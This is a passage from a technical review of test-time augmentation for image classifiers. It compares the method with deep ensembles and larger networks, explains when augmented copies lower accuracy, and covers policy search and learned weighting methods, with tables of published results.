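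With about 1,370 test images, those gains amount to roughly three and eight extra correct answers. The paper recommends test-time augmentation as the default and reports a significant result (p < 0.001), but that test compares the two ways of preparing the scans, both with averaging, rather than averaging with a single pass. Gains in medical imaging are also not guaranteed. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, accuracy fell for 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, though the images were tiny and the networks were trained without augmentation.

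### Comparison with deep ensembles

To compare test-time augmentation with deep ensembles, Ashukha and colleagues trained 50 separate ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and measured three ways of using the same number of passes. These are the error rates:

| Method | 10 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One network, random copies | 21.60% | 21.06% |
| Deep ensemble, centre crop | 20.90% | 20.63% |
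| Deep ensemble, one random copy per network | 20.16% | 19.39% |

One network with a single centre crop had an error of 23.86%. Relative to that baseline, ten augmented copies gave about three quarters of the improvement that ten networks did, and fifty copies gave 87% of the improvement that fifty networks did.

Test-time augmentation also combines well with ensembling. Ten networks, each given its own randomly augmented copy of the image, made fewer errors than fifty networks all given the centre crop, which fits the variance argument.

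To put different methods on one scale, Ashukha and colleagues introduced the deep ensemble equivalent score. It is the size of the deep ensemble that performs as well as a given method does with *k* predictions:

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, *m* is the method and *l* is the number of networks in the ensemble. A method's score is the ensemble size that would match its CLL, found by linear interpolation between the results of ensembles of increasing size. Snapshot ensembles reuse weights saved at several points in one long training run. On ImageNet, 50 snapshots scored only 4.2, equivalent to about four independently trained networks.

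Ashukha and colleagues do not list a score for augmentation alone, but their results allow an estimate. With 50 augmented copies of each image, the single ResNet-50 has a calibrated log-likelihood of −0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten networks, so its score is about 10. With ten copies, its log-likelihood is −0.851, worse than the −0.823 of five networks, so its score is below 5. They describe one augmented network as performing close to a deep ensemble with as many networks as there are copies. That is fair for accuracy, but it overstates performance as measured by their own score.

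On the CIFAR datasets, augmentation helped strong ensembles much less. With 100 WideResNets on CIFAR-100, the error was 15.77% with or without it, and with 100 VGG networks the error rose from 19.88% to 20.23%. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that CIFAR images are too small to yield many varied copies, whereas an ImageNet photograph yields many different crops. Image size cannot fully explain the result, because single networks gain a lot from augmentation on CIFAR-100. An ensemble may already average out most of the variation that small shifts produce.

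### What the same computation could buy

If you can choose the network, a larger one is usually a better use of computation than test-time augmentation. Running ResNet-50 on ten copies of an image takes about 41 billion operations, and in the most favourable result above this raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.4%. One pass of ResNet-152 takes about 11 billion operations and reaches 78.3% in Li and colleagues' list of standard weights. The larger network needs more memory, since it has 60 million weights instead of 26 million.

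The EfficientNet results are similar. B2 reached 82.04% with 20 random copies of each image, still well below B5's 83.78% in one pass. One B5 pass takes roughly ten times as much compute as one B2 pass, or about half as much as the 20 copies.

Better training can improve accuracy more than averaging predictions does, without adding computation to each prediction. PyTorch's older ResNet-50 weights have an accuracy of 76.13%, and its newer weights for the same architecture have 80.86%. That 4.7-point difference is larger than any gain from averaging in these ImageNet experiments.

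Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that a small network with test-time augmentation can replace a larger one when memory is limited. In their example, MobileNetV2 beat a single pass of ResNet-50 on Flowers-102, but only with learned weights for the augmented copies. With a plain mean, it reached 90.47%, compared with 91.72% for ResNet-50.

With the StableTTA variant that crops the feature map instead of the image, Li and colleagues raised the older ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 77.46% with about 0.01% more computation. Shanmugam and colleagues got a smaller gain from 30 full passes. The older ResNets, from 18 to 152 layers, all gained between 1.3 and 1.8 points. Newer networks again gained little, with ConvNeXt models improving by at most 0.15 points and EfficientNet-B4 losing 0.3. The method also depends on choosing the right crop size, since others did worse.

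None of these experiments compares test-time augmentation with higher resolution at equal compute. The compute a convolutional network needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so ten copies at 224 × 224 take about as much as one pass at 708 × 708. The EfficientNet result is only indirect evidence, because B5 is a larger network than B2 and also takes larger images.

For users who cannot replace or retrain their network, an accuracy gain of about one percentage point may be worth several passes per image, especially if predictions are not urgent. The first five or ten augmented copies provide most of that gain.

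## When transformed copies make predictions worse

Most of the accuracy gains in the previous section came from mild crops and flips, used with networks trained on crops and flips. Averaging can lower accuracy when a transformation removes the evidence for the correct label, is one the network never learned to handle, is too strong for the number of copies, or shows objects at an unfamiliar size.

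### Copies that lose the evidence

Shanmugam and colleagues examined ImageNet photographs whose predicted class changed under averaging. Crops pushed the predictions towards objects that were small or off-centre. In one photograph labelled "palace", averaging changed the prediction to "dome". Both are ImageNet classes, and a crop of a palace can consist mostly of its dome, so the prediction may be correct for the crop but still be marked wrong. The same happens with a plate of guacamole, or a table lamp and its shade. If the palace photograph had been labelled "dome", the same crops would have corrected an error.

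Photographs of several objects cause similar problems. If a picture labeled "piano" also shows a trombone, some crops contain mainly the trombone.

Crops and zooms also make classifiers confuse classes that look alike. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly in size, and a zoomed copy hides that difference. In another case, the prediction for an Egyptian cat changed to tabby when the zoomed copy showed mostly fur. Shanmugam and colleagues used a method that learns how much weight to give each copy, and it gave the copies with a 10% zoom no weight on any of the four ImageNet networks.

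Flowers-102 has no nested labels and no images containing more than one class, yet the effect of averaging varied by flower. Roses gained the most accuracy, because the networks had been mistaking them for flowers of a similar colour or shape, and a crop keeps the petal texture that distinguishes a rose. Bougainvilleas lost the most, probably because many crops cut out the white stamen that identifies them. A class's accuracy before averaging did not predict the outcome. ResNet-50 was equally good at primulas and sword lilies, but averaging helped only the primulas, whose photographs vary less in texture, scale and colour. These explanations are plausible but come from looking at the images, and no experiment tested them.

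Some of the apparent damage on ImageNet may come from its labels. Each photograph has one official label, although nearly 20% of the validation images contain objects from more than one class. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50 networks on crops of varying severity, then scored them against the official labels and a newer set that accepts any plausible label. On the 50 classes that severe cropping hurt most, accuracy fell by 5 points under the official labels but by only 1 point under the newer ones. For "barn spider", accuracy under the official labels fell from 63% to 47%, yet the most severe crops gave the best accuracy under the newer labels.

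The rest of the harm was real, since 37 classes still lost more than 4 points with the newer labels. An earlier paper on training crops, *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), had found that "palace" lost accuracy in all 25 comparisons, but it found no pattern in the names of the affected classes. Kirichenko and colleagues found one by checking which classes the networks predicted instead. For example, a severe crop of a car can look like a wheel, so a network trained on such crops learns to label wheels as cars.

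Training crops and test-time crops work differently, so these figures do not carry over directly. But Shanmugam and colleagues also used the official labels, so some of the new errors they counted are probably answers that a person would accept, though this does not explain the bougainvillea errors.

### Transformations the network never learned

A transformation can lower accuracy even when it leaves the evidence in an image intact, if the network has not learned to handle it. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026), a study of networks that outline organs in scans, warns that flips may hurt a model that was trained without them or that outlines a highly asymmetric structure. For two models trained without any augmentation, the team added random noise to a fifth of the voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) instead of flipping the scans.

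The largest reported losses come from the 2026 study of small medical images, in which averaging lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. The study used three datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels: tissue slides (PathMNIST), skin lesions and blood cells (BloodMNIST). It tested four models on each dataset, with 21,000 to 11 million parameters, using between 1 and 100 copies of each image. The models were trained without augmentation. ResNet-18 lost 31.6 percentage points on PathMNIST and gained 1.6 on the skin lesions, the only improvement. Geometric changes lowered accuracy more than intensity changes did. Including the unaltered image in the average reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

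Tissue under a microscope has no correct orientation, so by the symmetry argument, averaging predictions over flips and quarter turns should do little harm on PathMNIST, even for a network trained without them. The 31.6-point drop more likely comes from transformations that resample, discard or recolour pixels.

The study attributes the worse predictions to differences between the altered images and the training images, which batch normalisation makes worse because its stored statistics may not fit the altered copies. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) shows that computing the statistics from the test batch can reduce this kind of mismatch.

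However, batch normalisation explains only part of the MedMNIST losses. Logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and has no normalisation layers, also lost 5 to 8 points on two of the three sets. When the image is moved, this model multiplies its contents by weights meant for other positions. Re-estimating the batch normalisation statistics helped on BloodMNIST but not on PathMNIST, where the largest loss occurred, which suggests that stale statistics were not the main cause.

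Work on larger images also suggests that correcting statistics is not enough. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) fed a ResNet-50 images of a size it had not been trained on and rescaled its final activations so that their overall distribution matched the one from training, but accuracy did not improve. They suggest that one correction for all the activations was too crude, or that the earlier layers' behaviour had changed in ways that rescaling could not undo.

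The MedMNIST study is inconsistent about how the number of copies affects predictions. Its abstract states that the harm grows with more copies, but its results section describes a sharp drop with a single copy and a partial recovery as more are added. The second pattern is easier to explain, because one altered image gives the network an unfamiliar input and averaging several cancels some of the resulting errors. Strong transformations on CIFAR, described below, produce the same pattern.

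Test-time augmentation reduced the expected calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039 in one case and raised it from 0.011 to 0.136 in another. Averaging predictions that disagree lowers confidence, which can correct an overconfident model but make a well-calibrated one underconfident. This could explain both changes.

A loss of 30 points is unlikely for ordinary classifiers at normal resolution with ordinary crops and flips. The images in these results are extremely small. A one-pixel shift at 28 × 28 covers as much of the picture as an eight-pixel shift at 224 × 224, and a slight rotation blurs details that are only a pixel or two wide. Most networks in practical use have also seen some augmentation in training.

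Studies on larger images report smaller effects, which are not always gains. *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models* used 224 × 224 photographs of skin and 16 copies of each. Its main score was F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of mpox cases found with the share of mpox diagnoses that were correct. Averaging raised the F1 of a seven-network ensemble by 0.009 and lowered that of ViT-B/16 by 0.004. The dataset had only 876 original photographs, too few for either change to mean much.

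Results on dental X-rays varied more. *Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification* averaged over five copies, including flips and rotations:

| Network | One pass | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 60.8% | 63.2% |
| EfficientNet-V2M | 61.9% | 57.5% |
| EfficientNet-V2S | 81.2% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 81.2% |

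The paper suggests that high-capacity networks benefit and weaker ones cannot handle the extra variation. Network size cannot be the reason, because V2M, which lost the most accuracy, is larger than V2S, which gained the most. Accuracy before averaging matches the results somewhat better. Both networks that started above 75% gained about three points or more, while the three that started below 66% had mixed results.

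Unfamiliar transformations can also substantially reduce accuracy on full-size ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with a single-pass accuracy of 80.86%. Averaging its predictions over ten copies with affine changes, such as rotation, shearing and rescaling, lowered accuracy to about 76–77%. Averaging over ten flipped or cropped copies left accuracy roughly unchanged.

Still, a transformation that was absent from training is not always harmful, so a user cannot tell from the training recipe alone which transformations will work. The 128-copy policy of Shanmugam and colleagues consists largely of such transformations. Averaging the 128 predictions equally lowered the accuracy of a small CIFAR-100 network from 74.37% to 73.41%, but it raised accuracy slightly on all four ImageNet networks. The method for learning weights consistently favoured blurred copies, although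 no network had trained on blur, and gave no weight to changes of contrast or brightness.

### Training policies reused at test time

Molchanov and colleagues tested whether the transformations a network has learned to handle in training are safe to reuse at test time. They used CIFAR networks trained with a version of RandAugment, a method that applies randomly chosen transformations to each training image. Their version applied three at a time, at random strengths, including rotations of up to 60 degrees and heavy shearing. The last column of the table gives the result for ordinary random crops and flips.

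| Network and dataset | One pass | Training policy, 5 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies | Crops and flips, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 97.17% | 96.12% | 96.66% | 97.13% | 97.61% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 96.86% | 95.48% | 96.36% | 96.75% | 97.23% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.04% | 97.49% | 97.90% | 98.12% | 98.45% |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 81.67% | 79.89% | 81.82% | 83.21% | 83.21% |
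| VGG, CIFAR-100 | 78.07% | 77.21% | 79.68% | 81.72% | 81.30% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 84.06% | 82.46% | 84.64% | 86.12% | 85.53% |

With five copies, the training policy made all six networks perform worse than they did with a single pass. PreResNet-110 lost about one point on CIFAR-10, and a hundred copies only restored its single-pass performance. On CIFAR-100, ten copies beat a single pass, and with a hundred copies the training policy equalled or beat crops and flips.

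One or two badly distorted copies can determine the prediction when there are only five, but with a hundred copies, their separate errors largely cancel and the extra variety can help. A policy that is too strong for five copies can therefore be useful with a hundred, though few users would run a hundred passes per image.

Distorting images during training teaches the network to rely on evidence that survives the distortion, but at test time it only makes the images harder to classify. The best strength can therefore differ between training and testing. Molchanov and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks at a strength of 45 on RandAugment's scale, but for WideResNet on CIFAR-100, a search over test-time strengths selected 35. The performance of networks trained with only crops and flips fell quickly as the test-time strength increased.

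The same mismatch appears on ImageNet, where an EfficientNet-B2 trained with RandAugment was more accurate with random scaling, cropping and flipping at test time than with RandAugment, even with many copies. Kimura's advice to train with the transformations used at test time may still be sound, but it does not follow that one should use the training transformations at test time.

### Apparent object size

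Standard preprocessing makes objects appear larger in training than at test time. During training, most ImageNet recipes crop a random region covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and stretch it to 224 × 224 pixels, which magnifies its contents. At test time, they shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crop the central 224 × 224 square without enlarging it.

Touvron and colleagues worked out the size of the effect. If the training crop covers a share σ² of a square photograph, the same object's apparent sizes at test time and in training are related by

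$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{256}{224}$$

A training crop covering a quarter of the photograph has σ = 0.5, so the object appears 0.57 times as large at test time as in that crop. The ratio averages about 0.80 over the random crops. Convolutional networks have no built-in way to treat large and small versions of an object alike, so they have to learn this from examples.

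Enlarging the whole test image by about 1.25 should therefore help, and it does. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels and tested, in one pass, at other sizes:

| Test size (pixels) | Accuracy | Change from 224 pixels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | −47.6 |
| 128 | 65.4% | −11.6 |
| 224 | 77.0% | 0 |
| 256 | 78.0% | +1.0 |
| 288 | 78.4% | +1.4 |
| 320 | 78.3% | +1.3 |
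| 384 | 77.7% | +0.7 |
| 448 | 76.6% | −0.4 |

The best size, 288 pixels, is 1.29 times the training size. To confirm that the random magnification was responsible, Touvron and colleagues trained other networks on random crops of a fixed size. For networks trained at 128 pixels, testing at 224 instead of 128 raised accuracy by 2.4 points when training used the usual magnified crops, but lowered it by 1.0 point when training used fixed-size crops.

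Shrinking test images is much riskier than enlarging them. For a network trained at 224 pixels, increasing the test size from 224 to 448 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while reducing it to 128 lowered accuracy by 11.6. Lost detail explains only part of the larger drop, because a network trained on 128-pixel images reached 73.3% on them, 7.9 points more than the network trained at 224. At 64 pixels, a network trained for that size led by 33.8 points. A policy that includes shrunken copies therefore adds predictions at sizes the network handles poorly. The original ResNet evaluation mostly avoids this problem by using sizes from 224 to 640 pixels.

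The number of pixels also changes what the last layers receive. ResNet-50 turns a 224-pixel image into a final feature map of 7 × 7 positions, which it averages into one value per feature. A 64-pixel image produces only 2 × 2 positions, and the share of averaged values that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. Retraining the classifier and the last batch normalisation layer for 64-pixel images raised accuracy from 29.4% to 41.7%, still far below the 63.2% of a network trained at that size.

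Enlarging the whole image and zooming into a frame of fixed size both make the object larger, but zooming also cuts away the edges. The crop may then show only a detail of the object or miss it altogether. This may be why Shanmugam and colleagues' method gave no weight to the copies with a 10% zoom, even though slightly larger objects should suit the network.

Object size may also account for some of the gains credited to averaging. Copies made with the training crops show objects at the sizes the network was trained on, so each copy corrects the size mismatch and adds a prediction to the average. Ashukha and colleagues used such crops and reported the largest ResNet-50 gain in the previous section. No experiment has separated the two effects. But increasing the image size from 224 to 288 pixels added 1.4 points for about 65% more computation. Molchanov and colleagues gained roughly as much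 from 20 passes with a different ResNet-50. It makes sense to find the best image size for a single pass before adding copies.

### Checks before use

A labelled validation set is enough to detect most of these problems. One check is to apply each transformation alone to every validation image and compare the network's accuracy on the altered copies with its accuracy on the originals. A large drop shows that the transformation removes evidence or that the network cannot handle it. This check does not show whether averaging will help, because the effect can depend on the number of copies. The strong CIFAR-100 policy, for example, hurt with five copies and helped with ten. The full procedure therefore needs its own test, with the number of copies the user intends to run.

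The original image should stay in the set. In a plain mean of 30 copies it counts for about 3%, too little to preserve a correct prediction if the network misclassifies most of the other copies. Giving it more weight is a simple safeguard, and a later section describes methods that learn the weights from data.

Overall accuracy can hide losses in particular classes, so users should count corrected and newly wrong predictions for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues' work on training crops shows why users should also record which classes the images are wrongly assigned to. If palace images are misclassified as domes, the errors count as missed cases for "palace" and false alarms for "dome". Results for small classes need caution because a single prediction can noticeably change their accuracy. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so one changed prediction moves a class's accuracy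 by two percentage points. It is safer to pool related classes or look for the same confusion in several of them.

*A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, a study of bone lesions on X-rays, compared a single pass with the average prediction over four copies of the image (the original, its mirror image, and rotations of 5 degrees each way). In each of five rounds of cross-validation, the team chose the method with the higher balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies) on images held out from training, then scored that method on the test images. Using the test images to choose the method would have made the result look better than it was.

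## Learning which transformations to use and how to weight them

Labelled validation images can do more than expose a harmful policy. They can also guide the choice of transformations and the weight each copy receives. Kimura and Bondell (2024), in *Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes*, write all such methods as one weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m(x)\, p(y \mid t_m(x)), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m(x) = 1$$

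Dropping a transformation is the same as giving it zero weight, so selection is a special case of weighting. The weights may also depend on the image *x*, so a method can use different transformations for different images.

### Greedy policy search

Molchanov and colleagues build a policy one copy at a time. Their building block is the sub-policy, a short sequence of transformations with fixed strengths, such as a slight rotation followed by an increase in contrast. Each sub-policy produces one copy of the image. The search runs as follows:

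1. Draw about 1,000 candidate sub-policies at random.
2. Run the trained network on every validation image under every candidate, and store the predictions.
3. Start with an empty policy.
4. For each candidate, work out what the policy's average prediction would be if that candidate joined, and compute the calibrated log-likelihood of the result.
5. Add the candidate with the highest score, update the average, and return to step 4 until the policy is long enough.

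If the policy already has *t* − 1 members, with average predictions *π*, the next member is

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s}\ \mathrm{CLL}\!\left(\frac{t-1}{t}\,\pi + \frac{1}{t}\,\pi_s\right)$$

where *π*ₛ are the stored predictions for candidate *s*. A chosen candidate stays in the pool, so it can join again and gain weight.

This example shows one step of the search with invented numbers. The policy has two members, there are three validation images, and the temperature stays at 1 for simplicity, although the real search refits it for every candidate. Each entry is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class.

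| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.78 |
| Candidate A alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| Candidate B alone | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.77 |
| Policy with A | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | −0.75 |
| Policy with B | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.30 | **−0.73** |

The search adds B because B helps with the image that the current policy handles worst. Candidate A is better on its own, so ranking the transformations by their individual scores would have picked A.

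For CIFAR, the pool had 1,101 candidates. Of these, 500 applied three transformations at strengths up to the training maximum, another 500 applied three at strengths below half that maximum, and nearly all the rest left the image almost unchanged. A random crop and flip followed each candidate.

Step 2 takes most of the computation. The ImageNet search used half of the validation set, so 1,000 candidates needed about 25 million forward passes, about the same as running the network over the whole training set 20 times. The later steps only average and score stored numbers.

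The choice of score matters a good deal. Molchanov and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-100 with three different objectives and measured the accuracy of the resulting policies:

| Objective | VGG | PreResNet-110 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.17% | 83.01% | 85.71% |
| Log-likelihood | 81.89% | 83.55% | 86.22% |
| Calibrated log-likelihood | 82.21% | 83.54% | 86.44% |

Choosing policies by validation accuracy gave the least accurate policy on all three networks. Accuracy on 5,000 validation images changes only when a whole image is gained or lost, and many of the 1,101 candidates will differ by only a few images, so noise largely determines which is chosen. Log-likelihood reflects small changes in every prediction, but it also falls when strong transformations distort the network's overall confidence, which a single temperature parameter could correct. A search on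 uncorrected log-likelihood therefore tends to choose transformations that are too mild.

On ImageNet, the learned policies beat random crops and flips by little:

| Network | 20 random copies | 10 learned copies | 20 learned copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.63% | 80.69% | 80.93% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 82.04% | 82.09% | 82.23% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 84.54% | 84.44% | 84.62% |

The scores come from the 25,000 validation images that the search did not use. ResNet-50's gain of 0.30 points equals about 75 more images classified correctly and is probably real, while B5's gain of 0.08 points equals 20 more and could easily be chance. With only five copies of each image, B5 did slightly better with the ordinary centre and corner crops (84.26%) than with the learned policy (84.20%).

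With 100 augmented copies of each image on CIFAR-100, Molchanov and colleagues' search added 0.3 to 0.9 points over random crops and flips. Much of that gain came from using stronger transformations rather than from choosing individual ones. When they drew the transformations at random and tuned only their overall strength, they came within about 0.3 points of the full search. On CIFAR-10, the learned policies and the random crops performed almost equally well.

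The policies transfer well between networks. Policies found for ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B2 and EfficientNet-B5 all beat random crops and ten-crop on EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network. A user with a very large network can therefore run the search on a small one. In the CIFAR experiments, every transferred policy had a higher calibrated log-likelihood than crops and flips, and keeping the same dataset mattered more than keeping the same architecture. Molchanov and colleagues did not test transfer between CIFAR and ImageNet, which use different preprocessing.

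The search also adapts to how a network was trained. For networks trained with only crops and flips, it chose the unaltered image much more often and used transformations roughly half as strong. These milder policies still beat crops and flips on CIFAR-100.

A greedy search can miss transformations that help only in combination. Kimura and Bondell trained a small network on just 50 handwritten digits and averaged its predictions over various sets of copies. They repeated the experiment ten times:

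| Copies averaged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 62.1% |
| Rotated by 20° only | 47.3% |
| Rotated by −20° only | 47.5% |
| Original and 20° | 60.2% |
| Original and −20° | 60.4% |
| Original and both rotations | 62.5% |
| Original, both rotations and noise | 63.6% |

A search that started from the original and scored by accuracy would reject each rotation and never try the pair. The two rotations may work together because they tilt the digit in opposite directions, so some of their errors cancel. The standard deviations across trials were 2 to 5 points, so the gains in the last two rows may be due to chance. Still, the example shows why testing each transformation separately is not enough.

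### Choosing transformations for each image

A fixed policy applies the same transformations to every image, although a tilted photograph may need a rotation and a dull one may need more contrast. In *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation* (2020), Kim, Kim and Kim train a second, small network to predict the classifier's loss under each of 12 transformations. At test time, this network runs once on the image. The user then applies only the transformations with the lowest predicted losses and averages the classifier's outputs.

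The predictor adds about 1% to the computation, so running the classifier on only the best-ranked copy takes little more than an ordinary pass. Training takes more computation because the predictor learns from true losses, which requires running the classifier on all 12 versions of a training image. Yang, Liu and Yeh (2024) wanted to include the method in a comparison in *Deep Nets with Subsampling Layers Unwittingly Discard Useful Activations at Test-Time* but could not reproduce its results because of the computation required.

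The accuracy gain on uncorrupted ImageNet photographs was close to zero. The method mainly helps with corrupted images, which a later section covers. The correlation between predicted and actual losses on test images was only 0.30.

These losses are hard to predict because they depend on the label. In the earlier cat-or-dog example, the mirror image has the lower loss if the animal is a cat, and the original photograph does if it is a dog. Always picking the better copy would therefore require a good deal of information about the label, and a small network is unlikely to extract more of it than the classifier does. The network can succeed where the best transformation depends on something that can be detected without identifying the class, such as blur or a tilted horizon, but clean, upright photographs offer few such clues.

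*Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) introduces InstaAug, which chooses transformations for each image instead of using a fixed list. A network takes the image and outputs a probability distribution over transformations, such as the position and size of a crop. The user draws several transformations from this distribution and averages the classifier's logits over the transformed images. InstaAug can learn the distribution while the classifier's weights stay fixed, although some ways of parameterizing the distribution made training unstable.

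Weighting by entropy needs no labels at all. Chun and colleagues proposed it for transformed copies in 2022, and Yang and colleagues use this version for K classes:

$$w_m \propto 1 - \frac{H_m}{\log K}$$

The weight falls as the prediction entropy H rises, so confident predictions count for more. If two augmented copies give the three-class predictions from the first section, with entropies of 0.86 and 0.11, their weights are 0.20 and 0.80. The danger is that one confident mistake can outweigh several less confident correct predictions.

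Yang and colleagues apply weights to copies made inside the network. Their method reruns the network using feature-map positions that the network normally discards, which resembles shifting the image by a few pixels. It searches for the most useful positions for each image. With 30 passes of a ResNet-18, accuracy was 79.38% with a plain average of the features, 79.44% with entropy weights, and 79.88% with a small learned attention module.

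The search for suitable positions contributed very little to that last figure. When Yang and colleagues kept the attention module but chose the positions at random, accuracy was still 79.80%. They ran these tests on 5,000 images, so the difference is four images.

Shanmugam and colleagues also tried learning to predict the weights of ordinary transformed copies from the image itself. In all their experiments, this did worse than using one set of weights for all images. No published result here shows that choosing per image helps enough on clean photographs to justify the extra complexity.

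### One weight per transformation, or one per class

Shanmugam and colleagues keep the whole policy and learn how much each copy should count. Let *z*ₘ,꜀ be the logit for class *c* on copy *m*. Their simpler method, AugTTA, learns one weight per transformation, while ClassTTA learns a separate weight for every combination of transformation and class:

$$\text{AugTTA:}\quad \hat z_c = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta_m\, z_{m,c} \qquad\qquad \text{ClassTTA:}\quad \hat z_c = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Theta_{m,c}\, z_{m,c}$$

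A softmax then turns the combined logits into probabilities. ClassTTA can give corner crops heavy weight when scoring "rose" but little weight when scoring "bougainvillea", because these crops often cut off the stamen that identifies the flower.

Both methods use gradient descent to minimise cross-entropy (log-loss) on labelled images, and set any negative weight to zero after each step. Non-negative weights can be interpreted as measures of importance, and the constraint rules out solutions like the weight of −0.5 in the earlier example of Kimura's formula.

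AugTTA's weights do not have to add up to one. Thirty weights of 0.05 add up to 1.5, which multiplies the mean logits by 1.5 and is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 0.67. AugTTA therefore adjusts the network's overall confidence as well as the balance between copies, and part of any improvement in its log-likelihood may come from the confidence adjustment. A later section covers weighting methods designed for calibration.

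These accuracies use the standard policy of 30 copies. The last column uses whichever of the two methods did better on a small validation split.

| Dataset | Network | One pass | Plain mean | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | MobileNetV2 | 90.28% | 90.47% | 92.62% |
| Flowers-102 | Inception-v3 | 89.28% | 90.07% | 91.16% |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-18 | 89.78% | 90.21% | 91.02% |
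| Flowers-102 | ResNet-50 | 91.72% | 91.96% | 92.02% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 71.38% | 72.69% | 72.43% |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 69.66% | 72.45% | 72.79% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.37% | 71.02% | 71.06% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.78% | 76.91% | 76.75% |

On Flowers-102, where ClassTTA was chosen using the validation split, the learned weights clearly helped three networks. On ImageNet, they did better than the plain mean for two networks and worse for two, with an average difference of 0.01 points. Shanmugam and colleagues attribute the worse result for MobileNetV2 to the validation split, which led to ClassTTA being chosen when AugTTA would have roughly matched the mean.

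Learning had more room to improve on the expanded policy of 128 copies, which includes many unsuitable transformations. Learned weights beat the plain mean of those copies on all four ImageNet networks, by an average of 0.54 percentage points. But on all four, the plain mean of the 30 copies in the hand-picked standard policy was more accurate than the learned combination of 128. For ResNet-50, the plain mean of 30 reached 76.91%, compared with 76.36% for the learned combination.

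The learned weights show which transformations the networks could use. As mentioned in the previous section, copies with a 10% zoom received no weight on ImageNet. However, the first version of the paper, titled *When and Why Test-Time Augmentation Works* by Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, reports this for Flowers-102 instead. Both versions report that stronger zooms received lower weights on both datasets, which is the safer conclusion. The first version also gives a likely reason, at least for Flowers-102. The networks' predictions for the 10% zoom copies differed from those for the original image more often than their predictions for other copies did, most noticeably with MobileNetV2.

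### Labelled data and overfitting

AugTTA learns 30 weights for the standard policy and 128 for the expanded one. ClassTTA learns a separate set for each class, which makes 30,000 or 128,000 weights on ImageNet. Shanmugam and colleagues had only about 25 labelled images per class for fitting the weights and choosing between the methods. They recommend ClassTTA for datasets with few classes and plenty of labels. AugTTA is the special case of ClassTTA in which all classes share the same weights, so with unlimited data ClassTTA could not do worse than AugTTA.

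With limited data it can do much worse. Yang and colleagues tested both methods again with the released code, a large set of transformations and 20,000 labelled ImageNet images. These are the accuracies on the full validation set:

| Network | AugTTA, 30 copies | AugTTA, 150 copies | ClassTTA, 30 copies | ClassTTA, 150 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.55% | 70.28% | 69.09% | 66.40% |
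| ResNet-50 | 76.54% | 76.47% | 75.40% | 73.56% |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.33% | 72.46% | 70.58% | 67.81% |
| Inception-v3 | 71.65% | 71.98% | 70.80% | 70.34% |

AugTTA's accuracy barely changed as the number of copies grew fivefold. ClassTTA's accuracy fell on every network, and its ResNet-50 accuracy with 150 copies is well below the 76.13% that PyTorch's older weights reach in a single pass. Yang and colleagues say that ClassTTA has difficulty converging. Overfitting is another plausible cause, since ClassTTA has to learn 150,000 weights for 150 copies and 1,000 classes.

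Both methods may also have learned unsuitable weights because Yang and colleagues took the labelled images in this test from ImageNet's training set, which the networks had already learned from. Weights that work well on those images may not suit new ones. In their experiments, ResNet-18 scored above 79% on held-back images from the training set, about nine percentage points more than on the validation set. A user without separate validation images is likely to have the same problem.

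Shanmugam and colleagues took their labelled data from the official test sets, using 40% to fit the weights, 10% to choose between methods and the remaining half for testing. Yang and colleagues call this unconventional, because the results are not comparable with those on the standard split. They also object to the error bars, because each "run" applied the same fitted weights to a different random sample of test images, so the reported variation leaves out any uncertainty from the fitting. Shanmugam and colleagues' very small p-values (2 × 10⁻⁷ for the standard policy) have a related weakness, since they were calculated as if overlapping samples of the same test images were separate trials.

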